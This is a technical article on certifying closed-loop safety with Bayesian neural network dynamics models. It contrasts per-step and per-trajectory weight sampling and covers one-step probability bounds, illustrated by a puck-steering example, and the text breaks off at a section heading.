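# Certifying closed-loop safety with Bayesian neural network dynamics models

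## Background: closed loops, Bayesian neural networks and reach-avoid probabilities

In control engineering, safety certification is the attempt to prove, before a controller is used on a physical system, how the two will behave together. The physical system is called the plant. The controller reads the plant's state and picks an action, the plant moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. The controller and plant together form a closed loop. A proof about a closed loop needs a description of how the plant moves. Engineers often lack reliable equations for this, so they train a dynamics model on recordings of the plant to predict the next state from the current state and action. If the model is a Bayesian neural network (BNN), a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed weights, its predictions come with a measure of their uncertainty. The certificate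 is then a lower bound on the probability that the closed loop reaches its goal without an accident.

### A puck and a model of it

The running example is a small system from *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023), in which a controller steers a puck across a plane to a goal region, with an obstacle directly between start and goal. The puck's state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and the controller pushes it with a two-component force. In one time step, each position coordinate changes by 0.35 times the corresponding velocity, and each velocity loses 7 per cent to friction and gains 0.07 times the corresponding force component. These rules fully describe the plant and contain no randomness, so the same push from the same state always has the same result.

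The learner does not get these equations. It gets transitions (state, action, next state), which for this obstacle layout came from 15 episodes of 20 trajectories, none longer than 25 steps. The dynamics model fitted to them is

$$x_k = f^w(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k, \qquad u_k = \pi_k(x_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$, a vector of $n = 4$ numbers for the puck. The controller $\pi_k$ computes the action $u_k$ from that state, and the subscript on $\pi$ allows a different rule at each step. The function $f^w$ is the neural network with weights $w$. It maps six numbers (the state and action) to four. In the main experiments it has a single hidden layer of 50 units, so $w$ contains 554 weights and biases. The noise $v_k$ is a fresh draw at every step from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2 I$, so its spread is the same in every direction and at every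 state.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. The data $\mathcal{D}$ enter through the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$, the probability of the recorded transitions if $w$ were the right weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

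Weights that reproduce the recorded motion of the puck keep their share of probability, and weights that do not lose nearly all of it. What a certificate needs, however, is a distribution over next states, and this is the posterior predictive distribution. From state $x$ under action $u$, the density of the next state $\bar{x}$ is

$$p(\bar{x}\mid (x,u),\mathcal{D}) = \int \mathcal{N}(\bar{x}\mid f^w(x,u), \sigma^2 I)\; p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

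Each possible network gives a Gaussian centred on its prediction of the puck's next state. Averaging these Gaussians, weighted by the posterior, gives the density of the next state. The integral of this density over a region $X$ is $T(X\mid x,u)$, the probability that the next state lies in $X$.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The spread of the predictive distribution has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true dynamics, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the plant itself, which more data would not remove. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction for learned dynamics and adds that epistemic uncertainty should vanish in the limit of infinite data.

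If the puck has never visited the top right corner of the plane, networks that make similar predictions along its usual route will differ there in how far they predict a push will move it. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a few trajectories through the corner would remove most of it. If gusts from an open window also nudge the puck, a longer recording would improve the estimate of their typical strength but would not predict the next gust. In the model above, the posterior over $w$ must represent the epistemic uncertainty and $v_k$ the uncertainty due to gusts.

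A plain Gaussian $v_k$ describes gusts rather poorly. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore feed an additional random number into the network along with state and action, so that the noise distribution can vary across these inputs and have more than one peak. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) uses this model class to compute epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, so that a designer can penalise each by a different amount when choosing a controller. A single ordinary network that outputs a mean and a variance is inadequate because it captures only aleatoric uncertainty. As Chua and colleagues point out, its variance also takes arbitrary values on inputs far from the training data, where a warning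 would be useful.

The division between chance and lack of knowledge is not clean here. The true puck has no noise, so $v_k$, the term meant to represent chance, corresponds to nothing in the plant. Whatever $\sigma$ accounts for must be the network's failure to fit, which is a lack of knowledge. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues more generally that researchers use "aleatoric" both for the randomness of the process that produced the data and for the average spread that a model predicts once its weights are fixed, and that these two need not agree. This criticism seems right, and it matters here because a certificate uses the second quantity, while its reader usually has the first in mind.

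### Approximating the posterior

The integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule runs over all 554 dimensions of the weight space and has no closed form because the network is nonlinear in its weights. The predictive integral also has no closed form. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), an introductory text, divides the usual approximation methods into sampling and optimisation.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws a list of sample weight vectors from the posterior, 500 of them for the puck. It treats the weight vector as a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior density and records the particle's positions. It needs the density only up to a constant, so it doesn't have to compute the denominator in Bayes' rule. The method is exact in the limit of an infinitely long run, but it takes a great deal of computation on large networks. For these, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021)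 report in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

Variational inference optimises. It picks a simple distribution over the weights, nearly always a Gaussian, and adjusts its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. This is cheap, and a Gaussian is easy to integrate over boxes of weights, but a single Gaussian has one peak where the posterior may have many. (The puck experiments that Wicker and colleagues label as variational inference in fact used SWAG, a different recipe that fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through.)

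A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, and their disagreement is used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Chua and colleagues use five networks, each with a Gaussian output and trained on its own random resampling of the data. This procedure does not use Bayes' rule, but Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were closer than those of standard variational inference to the predictions of HMC on image and text classification. A later section shows that the choice among these methods changes the certificate, sometimes by a lot.

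### The reach-avoid probability

A reach-avoid specification has a goal set $G$, a safe set $S$ that does not overlap it, and a horizon of $N$ time steps. For the puck, $G$ holds the states whose position lies in the goal region, and $S$ holds the remaining states that are inside the arena and clear of the obstacle. Everything else is unsafe. Wicker and colleagues define the reach-avoid probability from a starting state $x_0$ under controller $\pi$ as

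$$P_{reach}(G,S,x_0,[0,N]\mid\pi) = \Pr\left[\exists k\in[0,N]:\; x_k\in G \text{ and } x_{k'}\in S \text{ for all } 0\le k'<k \;\middle|\; x_0,\pi\right].$$

So the puck must enter the goal by step $N$ and be safe at every step before it enters. Chaining the one-step probabilities $T$ gives the measure $\Pr$, which amounts to drawing new weights at every step. The next section covers whether one should do this.

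The definition places no constraint on the puck after it reaches the goal, so a trajectory that touches the goal at step 20 and hits a wall at step 21 counts as a success. It also applies only to the puck's state at each time step, not in between. At a speed of 0.5 the puck moves 0.175 units between steps, so it could clip the corner of an obstacle while moving from one safe state to another. To guard against this, a designer can draw the obstacle somewhat larger than it is.

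Plain safety has no goal and requires only that the state remain in some set $C$ at all steps from 0 to $N$. For the puck, $C$ would be $S\cup G$, since the goal region is also safe. As $N$ grows, the reach-avoid probability can only rise, while the safety probability can only fall. If every step carried a 1 per cent risk of an accident, the puck would stay safe for 50 steps with probability about 0.61.

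Plain safety is a special case of reach-avoid. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) obtains it by making $C$ the target, making everything outside $C$ the set to avoid, and counting arrival only at the final time. In the notation used here, one can get the same effect by adding a clock to the state, so that the goal becomes "in $C$ at time $N$" and the safe set becomes "in $C$ at an earlier time". One can also work with the complement, because the probability of staying in $C$ is one minus the probability of ever leaving it within the horizon. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) takes this second approach and notes that a lower bound on safety then requires an upper bound on its value function, whereas reach-avoid requires a lower bound. The two computations otherwise look similar.

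### Why iterating the model is hard

Put the puck at a known state $x_0$. With the 500 weight samples from HMC, the distribution of $x_1$ is an average of 500 Gaussians, which is perfectly manageable. The second step is where the trouble starts. The input to the network is now itself a distribution, and the density of $x_2$ is

$$p(x_2) = \int p(x_2\mid (x_1,\pi_1(x_1)),\mathcal{D})\; p(x_1)\, dx_1.$$

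Pushing a Gaussian through a nonlinear network (and through the controller, which may be a second nonlinear network) produces a distribution that has no formula. The third step takes that distribution as its input, and so on up to the horizon, which is 50 steps in the timings Wicker and colleagues report.

This problem exists even without Bayesian uncertainty, which makes it worse. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) considers a single fixed function with noise added to its output. Even when every distribution involved is known, the recursion generally has no closed form, but it can be approximated while tracking the error. *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true distribution at each step with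 a mixture of simpler ones. It bounds the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. This is the right kind of error for a safety claim. However, Adams and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier method, report that these bounds become uninformative after a few steps. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) extends this kind of propagation to distributions that depend on the controller's parameters.

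Researchers met the same difficulty earlier with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Explicit formulas give the mean and variance of the output for a known input, but they don't apply when the input is random, and the output is then no longer Gaussian. In *Gaussian Process Priors With Uncertain Inputs*, Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues forecast a simulated chemical process ten steps ahead and showed that the error bars were unrealistically small when each predicted mean was fed back in as though it were certain. They instead computed the mean and variance of the true output distribution and used a Gaussian with the same mean and variance in the next step.

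This remedy, known as moment matching, can predict states that the system never reaches. If half the puck's probable trajectories pass the obstacle on the left and half on the right, a Gaussian fitted to both groups has its centre in the obstacle, where the puck never goes. Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, argue that such approximations miss behaviour with several peaks and tend to underestimate uncertainty, so a check based on them can pass an unsafe controller. They derive a tube around the predicted trajectory that provably contains the state at each step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the true dynamics are a draw from the Gaussian process, which rules out any mismatch between model and plant. It also relies on known bounds for the extremes of a Gaussian process, which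 are not available for a BNN. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a BNN's predictive distribution is intractable and non-Gaussian even with the common approximations to the posterior.

### Success rates, confidence bounds and sound bounds

This literature reports three kinds of number that all look like "the probability that the puck gets there safely" but mean different things.

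A simulated success rate is a count. For one learned controller on the layout with the single obstacle, Wicker and colleagues ran 500 trajectories and report that a fraction 0.789 met the specification. This is an estimate of the reach-avoid probability, probably a decent one, and it guarantees nothing. (One should also ask what the simulation ran on. For the trajectories that the same paper plots, the main text has them running on the BNN, and a caption has some of them running in the real environment.)

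A statistical confidence bound starts from the same count and allows for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest tool for this, turns a success rate of 0.789 over 500 independent runs into the claim that the true probability is at least 0.72, with 99 per cent confidence. This means that if the whole experiment were repeated many times, at most one bound in a hundred would be too high. The bound applies to the average success probability over the distribution of starting states and disturbances used in the runs. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that guarantees from sampled trajectories bound a rate of violations and need not account for the worst case, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events.

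A sound lower bound, or certified lower bound, is a number proved to be at or below $P_{reach}$. It has no confidence level, and in the method of Wicker and colleagues it holds for every starting state in a small region at once. It may be far too low, since even zero is a sound bound for any controller. For the same controller and the same layout, their certified bound averages 0.212 over the state space. The gap of nearly 0.6 between this average and the 0.789 does not measure how loose the bound is, because the two figures cover different starting states. The average includes the 36 per cent of states for which the method could prove nothing and returned zero; over the other states it is about 0.33. A bound of 0.2 means that $P_{reach}$ is at least 0.2, so the puck may fail much less often than four times in five.

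A success rate or a confidence bound does not depend on the learned model if the trajectories run on the plant itself, but it does if they are simulated on the BNN. A sound bound of the kind described here always depends on the model. Results that depend on the model are conditional on the equation for $x_k$, which assumes that four numbers suffice to describe the puck's state and that a network of this size can reproduce its motion. They are also conditional on the posterior and on the approximation actually computed. Wicker and colleagues state that their results are valid with respect to a specific BNN posterior, so the same data and controller can yield a different certificate under a different inference method. The results are conditional on the noise law as well. If the table has a sticky patch in one corner, where friction varies from one push to the next, a single $\sigma$ for the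 whole plane is wrong there, and the bound can exceed the puck's real chance of success even if the proof is correct.

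## Drawing the weights once per trajectory or anew at every step

The reach-avoid probability of the previous section is built from the one-step probabilities $T$, each of which averages over the whole posterior. One could instead draw a single weight vector, run the puck to the end of the horizon under it, and then average over weight vectors. With the same network, posterior and controller, the two procedures can give very different probabilities, and a lower bound on one need not be a lower bound on the other.

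### Two probabilities from one posterior

Let $P_{reach}(w)$ be the probability that the closed loop meets the specification when the dynamics model is the single network $f^w$, with fresh noise $v_k$ at each step as before. Per-trajectory sampling draws $w$ once from the posterior and keeps it for the whole trajectory, which gives

$$P_{traj} = \int P_{reach}(w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

Per-step sampling draws a new $w$ at every time step, so the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. The state therefore follows a Markov process with kernel $T$, and $P_{step}$ denotes the reach-avoid probability of this process.

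The difference shows in the density that each procedure assigns to a whole trajectory $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from a given start. Per-trajectory sampling gives

$$\int \left[\prod_{k=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(x_k\mid f^w(x_{k-1},u_{k-1}),\sigma^2 I)\right] p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw,$$

and per-step sampling gives

$$\prod_{k=1}^{N}\left[\int \mathcal{N}(x_k\mid f^w(x_{k-1},u_{k-1}),\sigma^2 I)\; p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw\right].$$

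The two expressions are equal if $N=1$ or if the posterior has shrunk to a single weight vector. Otherwise they generally differ, because an integral of a product need not equal the product of the integrals.

Wicker and colleagues certify $P_{step}$. In Remark 1, they state that they marginalise over the posterior at each time step, so the weights do not stay fixed during a trajectory. They call this common in the literature and cite work by Depeweg and colleagues on BNN dynamics, but that work only partly supports this. Its algorithm draws a list of weight vectors at the start and runs each one through a complete simulated trajectory, which is per-trajectory sampling. Its formula for the expected cost, however, begins with the weight integral inside the product over time steps, a form derived by assuming Markovian dynamics, and the next line moves the integral outside the product. The derivation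 treats the two lines as equal, although in general they are not.

### Why a backward recursion needs new weights at every step

Wicker and colleagues compute their bound by working backwards from the goal. Their recursion assigns each state $x$ at step $k$ a single number $V_k(x)$, the probability of success from there. This makes sense only if the puck's probability of success at step $k$ depends on its current state alone.

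With fixed weights it doesn't. Suppose that for ten steps the puck has slid further than the average network predicts. Those ten steps are evidence that friction is low, so the puck will probably overshoot again. A second puck in exactly the same state, which has fallen short for ten steps, has different prospects. No single $V_k(x)$ can be right for both. In symbols, the density of the next state under per-trajectory sampling is

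$$p(x_{k+1}\mid x_0,\dots,x_k,\mathcal{D}) = \int \mathcal{N}(x_{k+1}\mid f^w(x_k,u_k),\sigma^2 I)\;p(w\mid\mathcal{D},x_0,\dots,x_k)\,dw,$$

and the whole history enters through the last factor.

Beckers and Hirche (2020), in *Prediction with Approximated Gaussian Process Dynamical Models*, work this out for Gaussian processes. After one averages over the unknown function, every simulated transition enters the prediction formulas just as a noise-free training point does. If the simulated state returns exactly to an earlier value, the same next state must follow. They regard this as a serious nuisance for control because standard tools such as Lyapunov stability analysis assume a Markov process, and because the matrix in the prediction formulas grows with each step.

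One can fix this by making the weights part of the state. The pair $(x_k, w_k)$ with the rule $w_{k+1}=w_k$ is a Markov process again, and a backward recursion over it would give the correct result. For the puck, though, the state grows from 4 dimensions to 558, and a partition that cut each dimension in two would have $2^{558}$ cells, or about $10^{168}$. Because $w$ never changes, the large recursion splits into a separate four-dimensional recursion for each weight vector. Running one for every weight vector in a continuum is still infeasible, but one can run a finite sample of them, and a later section describes methods that do something similar.

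The other repair puts into the state what an observer would believe about the weights. Let $b_k(w) = p(w\mid\mathcal{D},x_0,\dots,x_k)$ be the posterior after the first $k$ steps of the trajectory. Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b_{k+1}(w) \propto \mathcal{N}(x_{k+1}\mid f^w(x_k,u_k),\sigma^2 I)\; b_k(w).$$

The pair $(x_k,b_k)$ is Markov, because $b_k$ determines the distribution of $x_{k+1}$, and $x_{k+1}$ then determines $b_{k+1}$. This belief-state formulation is exact, and it would also suit a controller that learns while it runs. However, $b_k$ is a distribution over 554 numbers, so the value function has to cover every combination of a state and such a distribution. Per-step sampling skips the update and uses $b_0$ throughout, so it discards the information about friction that each step of the puck's simulated motion provides.

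Beckers and Hirche use an intermediate scheme that conditions each prediction on only the last $\bar m$ transitions. Setting $\bar m=0$ gives per-step sampling, and unlimited memory gives the exact process. Values in between give a finite-order Markov process that matches the exact one until the trajectory outgrows the memory. Beckers and Hirche also prove that shortening the memory can only overestimate the uncertainty of the next state given a particular past. The spread of whole trajectories can still be underestimated, so the result does not guarantee a safety margin for them.

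### A persistent error and a fluctuating one

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, give a one-dimensional example in which one can compute everything by hand. With the noise written as $v_k$, it is

$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + v_k.$$

$\theta$ is an unknown offset, caused for instance by a table that tilts slightly in an unknown direction. Per-trajectory sampling draws $\theta$ once and uses it at every step, while per-step sampling draws a new $\theta_k$ each time. Both $\theta$ and $v_k$ have mean zero and variance 1.

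If $\theta$ is constant, the state settles around $20\theta$, the solution of $x = 0.95x+\theta$. The offset therefore contributes a variance of 400 and the noise contributes $1/(1-0.95^2)\approx 10.3$, so the long-run standard deviation is about 20.3. If $\theta$ is redrawn at every step, it acts as extra noise, so the variance is $2/(1-0.95^2)\approx 20.5$ and the standard deviation is about 4.5. If $|x|>10$ is unsafe, a per-step calculation can correctly give a 97 per cent chance of being safe at a given late time, while someone who believes that the table has one fixed tilt should put the chance at 38 per cent.

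The same example shows why the result of Beckers and Hirche offers no protection. After $k$ observed steps, the remaining variance of a constant $\theta$ is $1/(k+1)$, so the next state has variance $1+1/(k+1)$. Per-step sampling uses a variance of 2 at every step. It therefore overstates the uncertainty of each step after the first, but still understates the spread of the trajectories by a factor of more than four, because it draws the errors independently at each step and they mostly cancel.

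Inspecting one-step predictions cannot reveal the problem. Hewing and colleagues compare two Gaussian processes with the same mean and variance at every input. In one, the sampled functions vary slowly, so an error at one state comes with a similar error at nearby states. In the other, they vary so fast that errors at different states are almost unrelated. The first behaves like the constant offset and the second like the redrawn one, yet $T$ is identical for both, as is anything computed from $T$ alone. The two processes differ in the covariance between successive values of the function, which per-step sampling sets to zero. According to Hewing and colleagues, the simulations of Girard and colleagues and the theoretical analysis of Polymenakos and colleagues, both discussed in the previous section, make this independence assumption.

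They also describe how to simulate without it, by drawing each new state from the Gaussian process conditioned on the earlier states of the same trajectory. The computation required grows with the cube of the horizon. A BNN is much easier to simulate, since one only has to draw $w$ once and keep it for the whole trajectory, but the hard part for BNNs is proving a bound.

Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, found the same mistake in the formulas that researchers use to propagate a mean and a variance through a Gaussian process. Those formulas treat the current state as independent of the unknown function. The current state is the result of applying that very function many times, so the assumption fails from the second step on. Their test case is the differential equation $\dot x=-ax+B$, where $B$ is an unknown constant with variance $\beta$. The correct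 long-run variance of $x$ is $\beta/a^2$. Propagation with a time step $h$ under the independence assumption gives

$$\frac{\beta}{a^2}\cdot\frac{ah}{2-ah}.$$

With $a=1$ and $h=0.1$ this is about 5 per cent of the correct variance, and with $h=0.01$ about half a per cent. Shortening the time step, which normally makes a numerical solution more accurate, therefore makes the variance less accurate here. The example of Hewing and colleagues fits the formula with $ah=0.05$, which turns the offset's variance of 400 into 10.3. On a nonlinear equation with a Gaussian process fitted to nine data points, the older formulas also disagreed with the spread of 5,000 sampled functions, and the disagreement grew as the step shrank.

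This dependence on the time step is a problem for certificates. If an engineer halves the time step and leaves the model's relative uncertainty unchanged, the number of independent draws per second doubles. More of the model's error then cancels, so the computed risk of drifting into a wall can fall even though nobody has learned anything about the puck. Ridderbusch and colleagues caution that for models that predict the state one fixed time step ahead, like the BNN here, a shorter step usually comes with more data. The extra data reduces the model uncertainty itself and may hide part of the error. They call for further study of this case.

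### Neither probability bounds the other

Two small examples show that per-step sampling can either overestimate or underestimate safety. A correction meant to make its certificates safe therefore can't assume that per-step sampling is always too optimistic.

In a simple example, a state starts at 0 and moves by a drift of $+1$ or $-1$ per step. The posterior gives each drift probability one half, and reaching $|x|=10$ within 10 steps is unsafe. If the drift is drawn once per trajectory, the state always reaches $+10$ or $-10$ at step 10, so the risk is 1. If the drift is drawn anew at every step, the state follows a random walk and reaches $+10$ or $-10$ only if all ten draws agree, so the risk is $2\times(1/2)^{10}\approx 0.002$.

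Suppose there are five equally likely models, four of which are harmless and one of which causes an accident at any step where it applies. If one model governs the whole trajectory, the risk of an accident is 0.2 for any horizon. If a new model is drawn at every step, a ten-step trajectory is safe only when all ten draws are harmless, so the risk is $1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$.

The fatal model illustrates a general rule that a per-step certificate is conservative when each model $w$ has its own accident probability $r(w)$ per step, the same at every state. The chance of staying safe for $N$ steps is the average of $(1-r(w))^N$ under per-trajectory sampling and the $N$th power of the average of $1-r(w)$ under per-step sampling. By Jensen's inequality, the first is at least as large as the second. The rule fails for the drift because its danger builds up along the trajectory. No single step is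 risky near 0, but many small errors in the same direction cause an accident. If nothing pulls the state back, a persistent error of size $\tau$ per step adds up to $N\tau$, while independent errors add up to roughly $\sqrt{N}\,\tau$, which is about seven times smaller after 50 steps.

Real closed loops contain both effects. A misjudged friction coefficient pushes the puck off course a little at each step, and a network that is badly wrong near the obstacle may cause a collision in a single step. A stable loop with integral action, which adds up past deviations and pushes against the total, eventually removes a constant offset completely, but it cannot remove an offset that changes at every step. With such a controller in the example of Hewing and colleagues, redrawing $\theta$ at every step would produce the wider spread. The plant alone therefore doesn't determine which probability is larger.

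The mismatch comes from averaging, and a worst-case calculation largely avoids it. The same choice has long arisen in probabilistic model checking, which computes such probabilities for finite models. An interval Markov chain gives only an interval for each transition probability. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes fixing one ordinary Markov chain at the start from choosing a new one at each step. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves that the two versions give the same bounds on the probability of eventually reaching a given set of states. In those chains, each state has its own intervals and no posterior weights the options. In a BNN, one weight vector governs all states at once, so the theorem does not carry over. Half of the reasoning still applies, because a bound that holds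 for every sequence of weight vectors from some set also holds for the constant sequences. A method that takes the worst weights at each step therefore also covers a plant with fixed weights in that set, though its bound is usually lower than one computed for fixed weights alone.

### The same choice in reinforcement learning

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning face this choice whenever they simulate trajectories from a learned model to train a controller. Chua and colleagues named the two options TS1 and TS∞. Their method starts several particles (20 in their experiments) at the current state and moves each one forward with a network from an ensemble of five. TS1 draws a network at random for each particle at every time step, while TS∞ keeps the same network for a particle throughout its trajectory.

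They give reasons for both methods. TS∞ matches the assumption that the true dynamics do not change over time, and it separates the two kinds of uncertainty: the average variance among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the variance between the networks' average predictions is epistemic. TS1 slightly discourages particles from splitting into separate groups, since no particle can follow one network's predictions for long. In their experiments on simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, the type of model mattered more than the method of propagating uncertainty, and the more advanced methods seemed to help only a little.

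The experiments measured reward, and the controller replanned at every step from the state it observed, so errors had little opportunity to build up over a long simulated trajectory. A certificate has to cover all $N$ steps in advance, without correction from observed states, so these results don't show that the choice is harmless for certification.

TS1, which uniformly resamples the ensemble member at each prediction step, has nevertheless become the default. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes it as the typical procedure, and *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) reports that most recent methods use it. ME-TRPO, an earlier method that trains its controller on an ensemble, also mixed models within a trajectory. The purpose was robustness, according to *Model-based deep reinforcement learning for accelerated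 learning from flow simulations* (2024).

Frauenknecht and colleagues criticise redrawing the parameters at each step because it adds randomness that the environment does not have, so that simulated trajectories spread too widely. Hewing and colleagues find that the trajectories spread too little. Both criticisms are correct, because Frauenknecht and colleagues compare the spread with that of the one real environment, while Hewing and colleagues compare it with the spread across all the environments that are possible given the data. In the example with the offset, the long-run standard deviation is about 3.2 for a plant whose $\theta$ is fixed at its actual value, 4.5 with per-step sampling and 20.3 with per-trajectory sampling. For generating training data one may well want 3.2, and Frauenknecht and colleagues propose a method, Infoprop, that estimates the model's error, removes its contribution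 to the randomness and stops a simulation once too much error has accumulated. This would be the wrong remedy for a safety claim, because the uncertainty about $\theta$ is what might cause the accident.

BNN models based on dropout appear to sample their weights once per trajectory. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's hidden units, and one can treat each such subset, called a mask, as a draw from an approximate posterior. In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen draw one mask per particle and hold it fixed for the whole simulation. They do this because PILCO, the Gaussian process method they set out to improve, ignores the correlation between successive steps and so, they note, underestimates future uncertainty.

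After each time step, however, Gal and colleagues also fit a Gaussian to all the particles and draw new particles from it. Each particle keeps its mask but continues from a new state that is independent of that mask. With many particles, the distribution of states then evolves exactly as if each particle drew a new mask at every step, with the same Gaussian refitting. Ridderbusch and colleagues attribute the underestimated variance to this loss of correlation. When Gal and colleagues left out the refitting, the simulated trajectories matched the real pendulum well, including its split into clockwise and anticlockwise swings, but the resulting controller held the pendulum up for only half a second. With refitting, the method reached a cost 25 per cent below PILCO's. They attribute this improvement to sampling whole functions from the dynamics model, which seems doubtful because the refitting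 undoes most of what a fixed mask was supposed to achieve.

In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Probabilistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gamboa Higuera, Meger and Dudek (2018) go further and keep the same masks throughout the optimisation of the controller. They do this because fixed random numbers make the gradients less noisy and the optimisation converge faster. They also redraw the states from a fitted Gaussian at each step. Researchers in this literature have mostly chosen how to draw the weights according to what trains a good controller. Wicker and colleagues could fairly call per-step sampling common, but its being common is little evidence that it gives the right probability.

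### Which probability fits the plant

The argument for drawing the weights once per trajectory is that the plant's dynamics are fixed, even though they are unknown. The puck loses 7 per cent of its velocity to friction in every step of every run, whether or not the engineer knows this figure. The posterior rests on the same assumption, because the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ multiplies the probabilities of all recorded transitions under a single $w$. Redrawing $w$ at every step of a prediction therefore changes the model between training and prediction.

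$P_{traj}$ is the correct degree of belief, given the data, that the next run will succeed, but it is not the success rate of any plant. If the true dynamics correspond to some $w^*$, repeated runs succeed at the rate $P_{reach}(w^*)$, and $P_{traj}$ averages this rate over plants that mostly do not exist. With the five models above, a hundred runs on the real system would produce either a hundred accidents or none, not about twenty. Someone deciding whether to switch the machine on still needs the 0.2, because it is the probability, given the data, that the next run will end in an accident. The per-step figure of 0.89 is neither a frequency nor a reasonable belief about a fixed plant.

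A plant's dynamics can vary because bearings wear, loads change, or a table has sticky patches. If the dynamics differed at every step, per-step sampling would have the right form but would draw from the wrong distribution. The posterior describes what the engineer does not know, and it narrows as data accumulate, however much the plant fluctuates. Real fluctuation belongs in the noise term, or in a random input to the network like the one Depeweg and colleagues use. Most variation is also slow compared with a control loop. A bearing that is worn at one time step is still worn at the next, so its wear is much more like a fixed unknown than a fresh draw.

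The strongest argument for per-step sampling is that it is tractable. It allows a recursion over four dimensions that proves a bound for every starting state at once, while the exact alternatives need 558 dimensions or a value function over beliefs. This justifies computing $P_{step}$, but not presenting it as the probability that a fixed but unknown plant will be safe, since in the drift example the probability of safety is 0.998 under per-step sampling and zero under per-trajectory sampling.

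How much the distinction matters depends on how wide the posterior still is, how long the horizon is and whether the controller corrects persistent errors. Checking this for the puck takes little computation. The engineer can simulate a few thousand trajectories on the BNN with the weights fixed within each one, and as many with new weights at every step, then compare the two success rates. If they are close, the per-step certificate is probably a fair guide to the fixed plant too, though the comparison is an estimate and the proof still covers only $P_{step}$. If the rate with fixed weights is much lower, the certified bound may exceed that rate, and the engineer should not rely on the certificate for a puck whose friction stays the same.

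## Bounding one step: which weights send a set of states where

A per-step certificate combines many calculations, each covering one time step. Each calculation takes a cell, which is a small box of states, and computes a lower bound on the probability that the puck lands in some target set at the next step. The bound must hold for every state in the cell, because the certificate does not record where in the cell the puck is.

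### A probability over weights

Write $Q$ for the cell and $Y$ for the target set. Some weight vectors send every state in $Q$ into $Y$, and the rest send at least one state elsewhere. The first group and its posterior probability are

$$H = \{\,w : f^w(x,\pi(x))\in Y \text{ for all } x\in Q\,\}, \qquad P_{all} = \int_H p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

The noise $v_k$ enters only when the steps are chained together. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, developed a method for bounding $P_{all}$ from below. They developed it for image classifiers and aircraft collision warnings, where $Q$ is a neighbourhood of one input, but the same mathematics applies when $Q$ is a cell of states.

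$P_{all}$ is stricter than a certificate requires. A certificate needs each state in the cell to reach $Y$ with high probability, and different states may do so under different weights. Suppose a cell holds just two states and the posterior just two equally likely networks, one of which sends only the left state into $Y$ and the other only the right. Each state then reaches $Y$ with probability one half, yet $P_{all}$ is zero. In general,

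$$P_{all} \;\le\; \min_{x\in Q}\; \Pr\nolimits_{w}\left[f^w(x,\pi(x))\in Y\right],$$

so a lower bound on $P_{all}$ is safe to use but may be needlessly low. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, regard the right-hand side as the more practical quantity, since a BNN's prediction for an input averages over the weights for that input alone. The two sides approach each other as the cell shrinks, at the price of more cells.

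### Weight boxes

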